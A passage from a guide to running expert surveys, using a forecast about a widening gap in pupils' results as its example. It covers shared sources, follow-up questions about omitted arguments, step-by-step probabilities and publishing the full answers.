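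**Many answers can draw on the same study.** Of the 31 people who wrote about cost, 24 name the same trial in one city. Their answers therefore don't count as 24 separate findings, and readers who want to know whether the argument is right should look at how that trial was run.

The organiser should send every expert the same dossier, with a few pages on the main arguments and evidence on each side, and ask a supporter and a critic to check it for fairness. The organiser should ideally collect the first essays before sending it, because sending it earlier would give everyone the same sources and hide which arguments they would have thought of themselves.

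**Organisers can ask experts about arguments they left out.** The organiser asks all 60 experts whether they had met the argument about cheap tutors, how strong they find it, and whether it changes their forecast. Forty-five reply, 18 of whom had never met it. After considering it, 15 lower their estimate of the chance that the gap will widen. The other 30 don't, mostly because they think free tutors help only pupils who are already motivated to use them. So some experts had left the argument out because they didn't know it, and others because they disagreed with it. The disagreement depends on how often poorer pupils use a free tutor, which researchers can measure. The 15 people who didn't reply to the second round may have different views, so the organiser should report them separately.

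**It helps to ask for the probability of the outcome and of each step.** One respondent might give the four steps in the printed essay probabilities of 80%, 70%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps happen. That makes the whole story 31% likely. They could sensibly give a wider gap a 55% chance, because it could come about in other ways. But if they gave the whole story 60%, they would be rating it as more likely than the wider gap it includes, the same mistake the students made about Linda.

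The organiser should publish the full answers from both rounds, the coders' decisions and the sources that respondents cited, removing respondents' names on request. Readers can then redo the comparison with the literature or check the ten disputed essays. Someone who learns of a new argument in 2030 can also see whether any respondent had already made it.

This takes much longer than printing a selection of essays, and some respondents will drop out with each extra round. If time is short, the quickest steps are asking for sources and publishing the full answers, which let other people do much of the remaining work.

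The organiser can no longer write that experts agree, but could report that 34 of the 60 respondents clearly expected a wider gap and another ten may have, that many of them relied on one trial, and that 15 became less confident after reading an argument they had left out of their answers.
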